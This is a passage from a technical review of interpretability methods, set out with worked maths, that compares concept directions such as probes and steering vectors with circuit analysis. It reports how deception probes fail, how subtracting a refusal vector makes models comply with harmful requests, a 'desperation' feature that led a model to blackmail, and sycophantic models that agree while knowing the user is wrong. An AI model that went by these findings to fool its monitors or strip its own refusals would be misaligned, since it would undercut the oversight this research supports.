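Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty $\lambda$ on each active entry. The combined dictionary has fewer active entries, so its loss is lower for any positive $\lambda$. But a component that reads colour by taking the dot product with $(1, 0)$ is connected to all four of the combined entries and only two of the separate ones. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combined dictionary would need 100 entries, and an SAE with room for them would again have a lower loss if it used them. An SAE might similarly learn one entry for lies about money and another for lies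 about health, while the model uses a single variable for lying.

### Ten neurons that compute a square

The next example is an MLP whose ten neurons together compute an approximation of $x^2$. One set of weights that works for $x$ between 0 and 10 is

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + \cdots + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-9).$$

For $x = 3$, the neurons' activations are $(3, 2, 1, 0, \ldots, 0)$, and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The formula is exact at whole numbers and close in between.

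The output is the dot product of the ten-dimensional activations with $w = (1, 2, 2, \ldots, 2)$, and the rest of the network receives only this number. Changing the activations along any of the nine directions at right angles to $w$ therefore has no effect. For instance, adding $(2, -1, 0, \ldots, 0)$ changes the output by $2 - 2 = 0$.

The activations alone don't single out $w$. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The tenth neuron is then zero for nine-tenths of the inputs, so it has almost no weight in the first principal component, but its weight in $w$ is twice the first neuron's. To find $w$, a researcher has to look at the output weights or already know that the layer computes a square.

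A researcher who chooses the concept in advance is in a better position, since a linear model trained to predict $x^2$ would find $w$. But the same researcher could also choose a concept that the network doesn't use. The distance between $x$ and 5 is an example, because it equals

$$|x - 5| = 5 - \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-5).$$

The direction with −1 for the first neuron and 2 for the sixth therefore reads out this distance exactly. Adding it to the activations also changes the output, by $-1 + 4 = 3$, even though the network only computes a square. In this small layer, a random direction of the same length typically changes the output by about as much, so comparing it with random directions would reveal the mistake.

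In a larger layer, the direction for $|x-5|$ might pass both the detection test and a steering test that only requires it to change the behaviour more than random directions do. Suppose an MLP has 40,000 neurons and computes 80,000 functions like the square, each using ten neurons, so that each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. A random direction is spread over all 40,000 neurons and typically changes the output for the square by less than 0.1, while the direction for $|x-5|$ still changes it by 3. The output weights, however, show that the network combines the ten neurons into a square and uses nothing else from them.

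The numbers are invented, but most dimensions of the GPT-2 MLP that Makelov and colleagues studied also have no effect on the rest of the model. The problem is weaker in the residual stream but remains, because later components may read combinations of directions other than the ones a researcher has chosen.

### Animals and attributes

Looking for one correct list of features may be a mistake. A model could represent 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness and each animal is a combination of attributes. Some circuits might look up facts about a specific animal, while others might use an attribute, for example to work out whether someone with an allergy is at risk.

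An example with two attributes shows the difficulty. Suppose the first axis is size and the second is furriness, with a bear at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an elephant at $(1, 0)$. The allergy circuit reads the second coordinate, which is 0.8 for the bear and 0 for the elephant. A circuit that stores the fact that bears hibernate takes the dot product of an animal's vector with $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives 1 for the bear and 0.6 for the elephant, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them.

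An analyst can describe the bear's activation as one unit of "bear", or as 0.6 units of size plus 0.8 of furriness. Adding the two descriptions gives $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice the actual activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but the strengths become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, none of which any circuit uses. So no single dictionary contains all the variables the circuits use at the strengths they use.

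The choice between animals and attributes as features affects how complicated the model looks. The allergy circuit connects to 1,000 features if the analyst describes the full model in terms of animals, while the circuit for a fact about bears connects to up to 50 if the analyst uses attributes. An analyst who started with the circuits would find that the allergy circuit reads furriness and the bear circuit reads "bear".

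One could object that only the attributes are real features here, since the model has no representation of a bear apart from them. It couldn't, for example, represent a bear with an arbitrary set of unusual attributes. But the hibernation circuit responds to one specific combination of attributes, which is hard to see in a description that lists them separately. Whether that combination counts as a feature is partly a matter of definition. The example doesn't show how often trained models are organised this way.

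Two different directions for honesty could both be correct if different circuits read them. One circuit might read whether a statement matches what the model recalls, and another might read a mixture of that and the role the prompt assigns. A researcher who found a low cosine similarity between the two directions would not have to reject either.

### Why circuits also need concepts

One reply to these arguments is that a description can be useful even if it doesn't match how the model divides things up. A person who knows that a model represents red squares and red circles has learned something about it, and can recover the effect of red on a later component by combining the effects of the two entries. An entry that is reliably active when the model lies would be useful to a monitor even if no component reads exactly that entry.

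The problem with this reply is that it is also an argument for using individual neurons. Every feature that a model represents as a direction is a combination of neuron activations, so a list of neuron activations leaves nothing out. Such a list is still nearly useless, because the right combinations are hard to find. SAEs do make progress, since separate entries for red squares and red circles are easier to combine than thousands of neurons. How much progress they make depends on whether people can understand the entries.

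A stronger reply is that weights don't show what a computation is about. A circuit that outputs "yes" when two vectors match could be checking a password or comparing a translation with the original, and the weights could be the same in both cases. Whether the circuit is safe depends on what its inputs stand for, which someone can find out only by running the model on texts and relating the activations to things in the world. Neither circuit analysis nor the search for concepts in activations makes it easy to notice that a model lacks a concept it ought to have.

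Many researchers therefore want both. Zou and colleagues argue that RepE is no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry, but they also call for research at both levels and for "staircases" between them, a term they take from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also presents the two approaches as complementary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls feature analysis useful but notes that it describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours come from components interacting across layers.

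The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, but they see this as a reason to pursue mechanistic interpretability. They argue that the divide-and-conquer methods common elsewhere in explainable AI can't provide that understanding.

### What a circuit could add to a readout

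A circuit could explain why a readout fails. The deception probe that flagged an honest Boeing spokesperson may have responded to a departure from the assigned role, but its score alone can't confirm this. A researcher could trace which components raised the score. If they were attention heads that drew on the role description, and blocking them lowered the score for this answer but not for real lies, the explanation would be well supported. The trace would also suggest a remedy, such as probing the activations before those heads write to them. Without it, researchers would usually add more training examples and hope that these cover the problem.

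More ambitiously, circuit analysis could help test whether a readout tracks the model's belief or the wording of the prompt. In Kumar's experiment, a probe scored failed lies almost as highly as successful ones, so it was probably detecting the instruction to lie. Suppose a model has been told to lie and claims that Paris is in Italy. A researcher could leave the text unchanged and edit only the activations that carry the recalled fact, so that the model now represents Italy as the right country. The score should then fall if the probe compares the claim with the model's belief, and stay the same if it detects the instruction. This test requires knowing where the model retrieves the fact, which circuit analysis is meant to find. It would not settle whether a retrieved fact counts as a belief.

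Circuit analysis could also help researchers predict where a readout will fail before anyone has collected examples of the failure. Poulis and colleagues had to test negated statements to discover that their early-layer probes gave reversed answers for them. They could have predicted the reversal if they had traced the computation and seen that the model doesn't combine "not" with the rest of the statement until later layers. There may be no test set for the kinds of lies that matter most, so a correct prediction of failure would be much more useful than another high score on familiar data.

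These are reasons to expect circuits to help, but they are not evidence that circuits do help. A circuit can also mislead in the same ways as a direction. It may omit backup components or apply only to the prompts on which a researcher found it.

### Evidence that would decide between them

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) requires mechanistic explanations to be causal and falsifiable. The same requirement is useful for the claims in this dispute, because several are so general that almost any result could seem to fit them.

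| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A tested direction is enough | The score predicts behaviour in domains chosen beforehand, with about the expected number of errors | Frequent failures that the earlier tests gave no reason to expect |
| Circuits can't explain complex behaviour | Proposed circuits grow to include most of the model as the prompts become more varied | A small circuit, with its backups, accounts for the behaviour on new prompts |
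| Activations alone give the wrong features | Later components ignore the features found or read quite different combinations | Later components read the same features, at the same strengths |
| Circuits make readouts more reliable | Researchers who know the circuit predict a probe's failures better than those who have only its test results | Both groups predict the failures equally well |

The last comparison is the most useful to someone who already has a working probe, because it measures the benefit directly. It should also include the time spent. If a team needs months to trace a circuit, the circuit has to be more useful than the harder test data the team could have collected in those months.

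Until such comparisons exist, whether to add circuit analysis depends on how the readout will be used. For picking out transcripts to review, or for steering that has passed its tests, the measured error rate matters more than its cause. The results of circuit research so far don't justify requiring circuit analysis before every use of a probe.

To make confident claims about a model's beliefs, or about kinds of deception that nobody has been able to test, a researcher who has found a direction in the model's activations would also need to know what information influences that direction, through which circuits, and whether the model could carry out the same deception without using it. Further tests on similar data would add little support for these claims.

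## Tracing a direction through the model's weights

To trace a concept direction to a circuit, a researcher looks for the components that move activations along the direction and the later components that respond to it. In the residual stream, simple arithmetic gives a list of candidates for both. The researcher then has to intervene on these candidates to find out which ones matter when the model runs.

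### What writes the direction

Because the residual stream vector $h$ is a sum, its score for a direction $v$ splits into contributions from the token embedding $e$ and from the outputs $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ of all earlier heads and MLPs at that position:

$$v \cdot h = v \cdot e + v \cdot o_1 + v \cdot o_2 + \cdots$$

Researchers call this direct attribution. Suppose a small model has two heads and an MLP before the layer with a deception direction. At the last token of a lie, the dot products with the direction are 0.2 for the embedding, 1.5 for head A, 0.1 for head B and −0.4 for the MLP, which add up to a score of 1.4.

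Head A contributes the most, but it may add about 1.5 whatever the text says. A comparison with an honest answer could look like this:

| Component | Lie | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MLP | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Score | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The MLP accounts for nearly all of the difference, even though its contribution to the lie's score is negative. Contributions on a single prompt therefore don't reliably show what distinguishes lies from honest answers.

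Direct attribution also credits only the component that made the last addition. If a head copied information from an earlier token, the components that put it there get no credit. For heads, the researcher can go back another step. Position $j$ contributes

$$A_{ij}\; v \cdot (W_O W_V x_j) = A_{ij}\, \big((W_O W_V)^T v\big) \cdot x_j$$

to the head's part of the score at position $i$. The right-hand side is again a dot product, this time between the stream at the earlier position and a new direction, $(W_O W_V)^T v$. The researcher can split $x_j$ into the outputs of still earlier components and repeat the calculation. This doesn't work for an MLP, because its nonlinear function means that no fixed direction in its input accounts for its output on every text.

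Another complication is self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has removed. Removing head A should lower the lie's score by 1.5, but the score will drop by less if the MLP, which comes after head A, makes up for part of the loss, as later layers did in Chinchilla.

Direct attribution can also miss a backup head, because a head that contributes nothing while the main head is working has an attribution of zero. To look for backups, the researcher can ablate the main head, repeat the calculation and see which contributions have grown.

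### What reads the direction

To find out how a later component responds to $v$, the researcher multiplies $v$ by that component's weights.

- For an MLP, $W_{\text{in}} v$ has one entry per neuron, which gives the change in that neuron's input for each unit of $v$.
- For a head's OV part, $W_O W_V v$ is the vector the head would write if it put all its attention on a position containing one unit of $v$.
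- For a head's QK part, the dot product of $W_Q^T W_K v$ with $x_i$ gives the change in the attention score from position $i$ to a position containing $v$. If $v$ is at position $i$ instead, the relevant vector is $W_K^T W_Q v$.

Some models also add a constant vector, or bias, when they compute queries and keys. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write out the resulting terms. One of them, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, doesn't depend on position $i$, so a head can favour tokens that contain $v$ whatever the query is. A researcher who multiplies only the weight matrices will miss this effect.

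The model normalises the stream before it reaches any of these matrices. A common method, RMSNorm, turns $h$ into

$$\frac{\gamma \odot h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a vector of trained weights, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The divisor changes with the input but affects only the length of the vector. The weights $\gamma$ are the same for every input and can change its direction, so a component receives $\gamma \odot v$ and not $v$.

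For example, if $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = (2, 1, 0.5)$, then $\gamma \odot v = (1.2, 0, 0.4)$. The direction excites a neuron with input weights $(1, 0, -1)$, because the dot product of those weights with $\gamma \odot v$ is 0.8. Using $v$ without $\gamma$ would give −0.2 and make the direction appear to inhibit the neuron. Adding a large amount of $v$ to the stream also increases the divisor, which shrinks everything else the component receives.

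Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, include $\gamma$ when they pass a steering vector through a head's OV part. When they applied the unembedding directly to one of their refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens were meaningless. After the vector passed through one particular head, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". But Cheng and colleagues picked the tokens they display from the top 20, so the result looks a little cleaner than it was.

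A head can also do several unrelated things, only one of which involves $v$. Ahmad and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split a head's matrices into a sum of terms that each read one direction and write another. They then trained a mask to switch off as many terms as possible while preserving the model's predictions. In the name-mover heads of the indirect-object circuit, only a few terms mattered for the task.

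Some heads read and write the same direction. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the idealised version has a QK part $\kappa v v^T$ and an OV part $\lambda v v^T$. If $s_i$ is the concept score at position $i$, the head changes it to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\kappa\, s_i s_j).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1$, and two tokens that can attend to each other have scores of 2 and 0. The first token puts 98% of its attention on itself, and its score rises to 2.98. The second splits its attention equally between the two tokens, and its score rises to 0.5. The gap between their scores grows from 2 to 2.48.

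Goldberg and colleagues found heads with some alignment of this kind for every concept in every model they studied. Ablating these heads narrowed the gap between the highest-scoring tokens and the rest more than ablating random heads did. A head like this can have a large direct attribution without computing whether the concept is present, because it amplifies a difference that earlier components created.

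### Connections that exist only in the weights

A large dot product between a direction and a component's weights shows that the component could respond to that direction, but it may never do so in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated the weights between pairs of learned features in a language model. Many of the largest weights connected features with no clear relation to each other. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so some overlap strongly even though they are never active together.

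To reduce this interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is when $j$ is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activities. If feature $i$ has an activity of 3 whenever $j$ is active, a weight of 0.2 counts as 0.6. If they are never active together, even a very large weight counts as zero. The correction makes the list of connections easier to interpret, but it can also rank a tiny weight highly because two features often occur together.

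In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic used this measure to predict which features would steer a model. Two features seemed to represent "green", but only one affected the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass. That feature had strong connections to features for naming colours. The other was connected to features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the prompt asked for the hex value of green.

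They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to steer the model. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when the descriptions included downstream connections. This is a modest gain on a small test, and the researchers present it as preliminary. They also used the method on several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail when they amplified it.

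### Activation patching

To test a connection, researchers compare a clean run that shows the behaviour with a corrupted run that doesn't. For example, the clean prompt might tell the model to lie and the corrupted one to be honest. In activation patching, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one component's output with its value from the clean run. If the model becomes more likely to lie, that output carries some of the information that led the model to lie in the clean run. Copying the whole output avoids the subspace patching illusion, which can arise when researchers copy only the part along a learned direction.

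Patching an edge changes what component $q$ receives from component $p$ without changing what any other component receives from $p$. The result is measured with a metric $m$, often the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. The edge's indirect effect is the value of $m$ after the patch minus its value before.

Testing every edge this way is expensive. In Qwen 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues count 195,865 edges from the layer where they steer onwards, so patching each one on 100 prompts would take almost 20 million runs. They instead estimate all the effects with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

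$$\text{IE}(p \to q) \approx (o_p - o_p^*)^T\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\, m\big(z^* + \tfrac{k}{T}(z - z^*)\big)}{\partial x_q}.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $o_p$ and $o_p^*$ are the outputs of $p$ in the clean and corrupted runs, so their difference is the change that a patch would make.
- $z$ and $z^*$ are the clean and corrupted inputs as vectors, and $T$ is the number of steps from one to the other.
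- The derivative measures how much $m$ would change if the input $x_q$ to component $q$ changed slightly at step $k$.

The estimate is therefore the change in $p$'s output multiplied by the result's average sensitivity to that output. An estimate from a single gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose that $m = \text{ReLU}(x_q - 1)$, and that $p$'s output raises $x_q$ from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so using it alone would give an estimate of zero. With ten steps, $x_q$ takes the values 0.2, 0.4, …, 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the last five and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The averaged estimate is not always exact, so it is sensible to patch the most important edges directly as well.

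Cheng and colleagues adapt the formula to trace a steering vector. Both runs use the same text, but one adds the vector at the steering layer. The ten intermediate steps add a tenth of the vector, two tenths and so on. They calculate the effects at each token of the answer where the steered and unsteered models would choose different next tokens, then average them. This traces only what happens downstream of the vector. A researcher can trace what happens upstream by using the score $v \cdot h$ as the metric and comparing two contrasting prompts.

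### From edge scores to a circuit

Keeping only the edges with the highest scores may leave some of them disconnected from the output. Suppose the edge from a head to an MLP scores 0.7 and the edge from that MLP to the output scores 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 keeps the first edge and drops the second, so nothing the head sends to the MLP can reach the output.

A greedy procedure can avoid this by starting at the output. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, along with the component at the other end. It would have to add the edge from the MLP to the output before it could add the edge from the head to the MLP. Stopping later produces a larger circuit.

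The usual measure of a circuit $C$ is its faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that it recovers:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ its value with every edge at baseline, and $m(C)$ its value with only the edges outside the circuit at baseline. Suppose these are 4, −2 and 3.1. The faithfulness is then

$$\frac{3.1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{5.1}{6} = 0.85,$$

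which is the minimum that Cheng and colleagues require before they call a circuit faithful. The result depends on the baseline. They use the activations from the unsteered run, but other researchers use zeros or averages.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. It would be about 1.17 if the circuit alone gave $m(C) = 5$. A score above 1 means the circuit shows the behaviour more strongly than the full model does, probably because it leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

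One check is to measure the faithfulness of the complement, meaning all the edges outside the circuit. If its faithfulness is well above zero, those edges can produce part of the behaviour on their own. The check can reveal backup components, whose edges may score low while the main components work. For Cheng and colleagues' refusal circuits, the complement's faithfulness was near zero at every size.

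Another check is to compare the circuit with random ones. Cheng and colleagues chose random circuits with twice as many edges and found that their faithfulness was below 10%. This rules out the possibility that almost any large set of edges would work, but the test is easy to pass because random edges rarely form a complete path to the output. A circuit of the same size for a different behaviour would be a harder comparison.

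None of these checks shows that the circuit applies to other prompts. A circuit built from one sentence template may include heads that track a word's position in that template. Cheng and colleagues included only examples in which steering changed the model's behaviour, so their circuits can't explain why steering sometimes fails. Researchers can test whether a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it by measuring faithfulness on prompts whose format and subject differ from those used to score the edges.

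### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLPs doesn't show what each MLP is doing. Transcoders give more detail by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs an activation from itself. The transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, which blocks direct attribution.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ as the stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activities $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

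$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The researchers then build an attribution graph for a single prompt:

1. They run the original model and hold its attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to predict. The output now matches the original exactly.
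3. They draw an edge from each active feature, input token or error term to each later feature and to the output. Its strength is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activity times the total weight of all the linear paths between the two.
4. They remove the least influential nodes. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain and explain about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the proposed mechanism by changing the features in the original model.

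Because the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the edges into a feature add up to the input of its JumpReLU function. A concept direction can replace the feature's encoder vector in this calculation. The graph then splits the concept score into contributions from individual features instead of whole MLPs.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the approximate size but gave the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6.

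The fixed attention patterns are a serious limitation. A graph can show what a head copied from an earlier token but not why the head attended to that token. If a model deceives by attending to different parts of the prompt, the graph may omit the decisive step.

Error terms leave another gap because they have no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to input tokens and the rest to error terms. When each layer had its own transcoder, only 37% led back to tokens.

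The replacement model can also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, graphs from single-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to features in the first layer. Its sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts, since one feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of features. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post in which Lange and colleagues argue that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits.

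Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a short, tested step than for a long, untested chain. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports finding interesting structure with the method, but also hints that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism down in different ways.

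In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their largest transcoder for it had 30 million features. The open versions are for much smaller models. They include Neuronpedia's for Llama 3.2 1B and one with 426,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text.

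### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts, so it needs no replacement model. Researchers at Apollo Research began this work, and several continued it at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

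The earliest version used parts as large as the whole model and kept those with the highest attributions. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes, its successor uses much smaller parts and learns which ones an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a harder test of whether the remaining parts are really unnecessary. Their method trains for four things at once:

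1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T$, plus a small remainder. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with $V_c$ and outputs that multiple of $U_c$.
2. A second network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. The method multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1, and trains the pieces and importances to keep the model's output nearly the same. It draws some of these numbers at random and chooses others with an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the most damaging combination.
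4. A penalty keeps importances low and discourages pieces that matter on many different tokens.

The third step catches pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that tests only joint removal could discard them. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so both count as important. The test is less helpful when either of two pieces is enough by itself, because marking one as important satisfies the requirement and the explanation may omit the other.

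The pieces are possible readers and writers of a concept direction $v$. The dot product of $V_c$ with $\gamma \odot v$ shows how strongly a piece reads the direction. For a piece that outputs to the stream, the dot product of $U_c$ with $v$ shows how strongly it writes the direction. These pieces can span several heads, unlike the terms that Ahmad and colleagues found within single heads. Interference remains a problem, so identifying which pieces matter on a given text requires the importances.

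In their own examples, Bushnaq and colleagues start from prompts. After "The princess lost", their model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Without using an adversary, they first looked for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this answer, and found six. Some carried the information that the princess is female, and others detected a verb that a pronoun could follow. With these six alone, the probability rose to 0.895.

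This circuit would look excellent by the usual measure of faithfulness. But when the adversary partly restored some of the supposedly unimportant pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues also used the adversary during the search, they kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. They conclude that many published circuits probably also leave out components that matter, because the methods that found them had no adversarial test.

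How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The six pieces show one way to produce the answer, and they also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". They don't show how the full model rules out other answers. But a failure under attack doesn't prove that every missing piece matters on ordinary text, because an adversary can also exploit combinations of pieces that would never occur in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much robustness to require.

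The decomposition is only partly robust. An adversary optimised for 20 steps did moderate damage, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25.3. With only the important pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8–12% of its training. The graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another, but not the calculation that connects them.

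The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 mattered at a typical token. Researchers had applied the previous version of the method to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Both models are far smaller than the ones researchers use to test deception probes, and it isn't known whether the method would work on models that large.

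## What studies combining directions and circuits have found

A few studies have started from a concept direction and looked for the components that produce it or respond to it. The two most detailed are about refusal and sycophancy.

### Refusal steering in three models

Cheng and colleagues studied how a steering vector for refusal changes what a model writes. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and computed each vector as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. Adding the vector reduced the share of harmless requests the models answered from at least 99% to at most 3%. Subtracting it made them comply with most harmful requests.

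To find the components that carry this effect, Cheng and colleagues estimated the effect of every connection from the steering layer onwards and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Model | Connections | In the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

About a tenth of the connections account for most of the effect. But Qwen's circuit has 16,100 connections, 18 times as many as Gemma's, and that is too many for a person to read through to understand refusal.

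Quite different vectors can act through mostly the same circuit. For Gemma and Llama, the researchers trained two more vectors at the same layer, one to make the desired responses more probable and the other to make them more probable relative to undesired ones. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet for any two of them, about 90% or more of the connections in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of the connections would share only about 10%. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others.

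Dissimilar vectors can have the same effect if later components read only the part they share. For example, the vectors $(0.55, 0.835, 0)$ and $(0.55, 0, 0.835)$ both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is only $0.55 \times 0.55 \approx 0.30$, but they have the same effect on components that read only the first axis. There is some evidence that the refusal vectors share a part in this way. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the entries of each vector that mattered most for refusal, the vectors had more of these entries in common than expected by chance.

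However, the three vectors were not independent. The researchers trained the second and third using examples of models complying with harmful requests, which they generated by steering with the first vector, so the trained vectors partly learned to imitate it. It is also unclear how much of the overlap is specific to refusal, because some connections, such as those from late MLPs to the output, may matter for almost any large change in what a model writes. Tracing a vector for an unrelated concept from the same layer would have shown how many of the shared connections are of this kind, but the study covered only refusal.

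### What happened when attention patterns were frozen

Cheng and colleagues then tested how the vector acts on attention heads. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention patterns, then ran it with steering but forced it to use the saved patterns. In other tests, they blocked the vector's effect on the values that heads copy, or its direct effect on the MLPs. The table shows the loss in steering performance, averaged over the three models and both directions of steering.

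| What the test blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attention patterns | 8.8 points | 3–15 |
| All effects on the values | 64.0 points | 47–96 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the values | 47.0 points | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.2 points | 23–76 |

The first figure, which the paper reports as a drop of 8.83%, is an average of differences in percentage points. On harmful requests, for example, Llama's rate fell from 85% to 70%, a relative loss of about 18%. Even so, changes in attention patterns mattered much less than changes in the copied values.

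Part of this result follows from how the researchers steered. They added the same vector $s$ at every token, and a head's attention weights add up to one. Ignoring normalisation, the head therefore passes on the same contribution wherever it attends:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V s = W_O W_V s.$$

The effect on the keys also partly cancels. If the vector raises every attention score by the same amount, the softmax weights don't change. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 5 and 4. The cancellation isn't exact because the models rescale each token's activation and adjust for its position. The vector can also still affect attention by changing the queries.

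The experiment shows that steered refusal hardly depends on changes in attention patterns, but ordinary refusal might. When a model refuses without steering, the relevant information may be at only a few tokens, such as those of a harmful phrase, and attention heads could respond by attending to those tokens. The saved patterns also came from runs on text that included whatever the steered model had already written, so the test didn't block the influence of an opening like "I cannot".

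The circuit revealed two things that the vector alone could not. A low cosine similarity between two refusal vectors is poor evidence that they work differently, and a head in layer 17 of Gemma counteracted the steering by removing harm-related content. Avoiding such heads might make steering more efficient, but the researchers didn't test this.

They tried one practical application, using the estimated effects to decide which entries of a vector to set to zero. This let them remove about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the steering performance. Removing the entries with the smallest values, which requires no circuit analysis, worked up to about 80%, and removing entries at random worked up to about 40%. Using the circuit scores was therefore better than removing the smallest values, though only slightly for Gemma.

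### Sycophancy and false statements

A model that agrees with a user's false belief may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected the error and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation with evidence from twelve open models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey split 400 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, into two halves. Pandey turned one half into claims by a user, of the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", and the other half into statements for the model to judge as true or false. For each format, Pandey computed a direction as the difference in mean last-token activations between prompts with wrong answers and prompts with right ones. No question appeared in both halves, so a similarity between the two directions can't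 come from shared names or facts.

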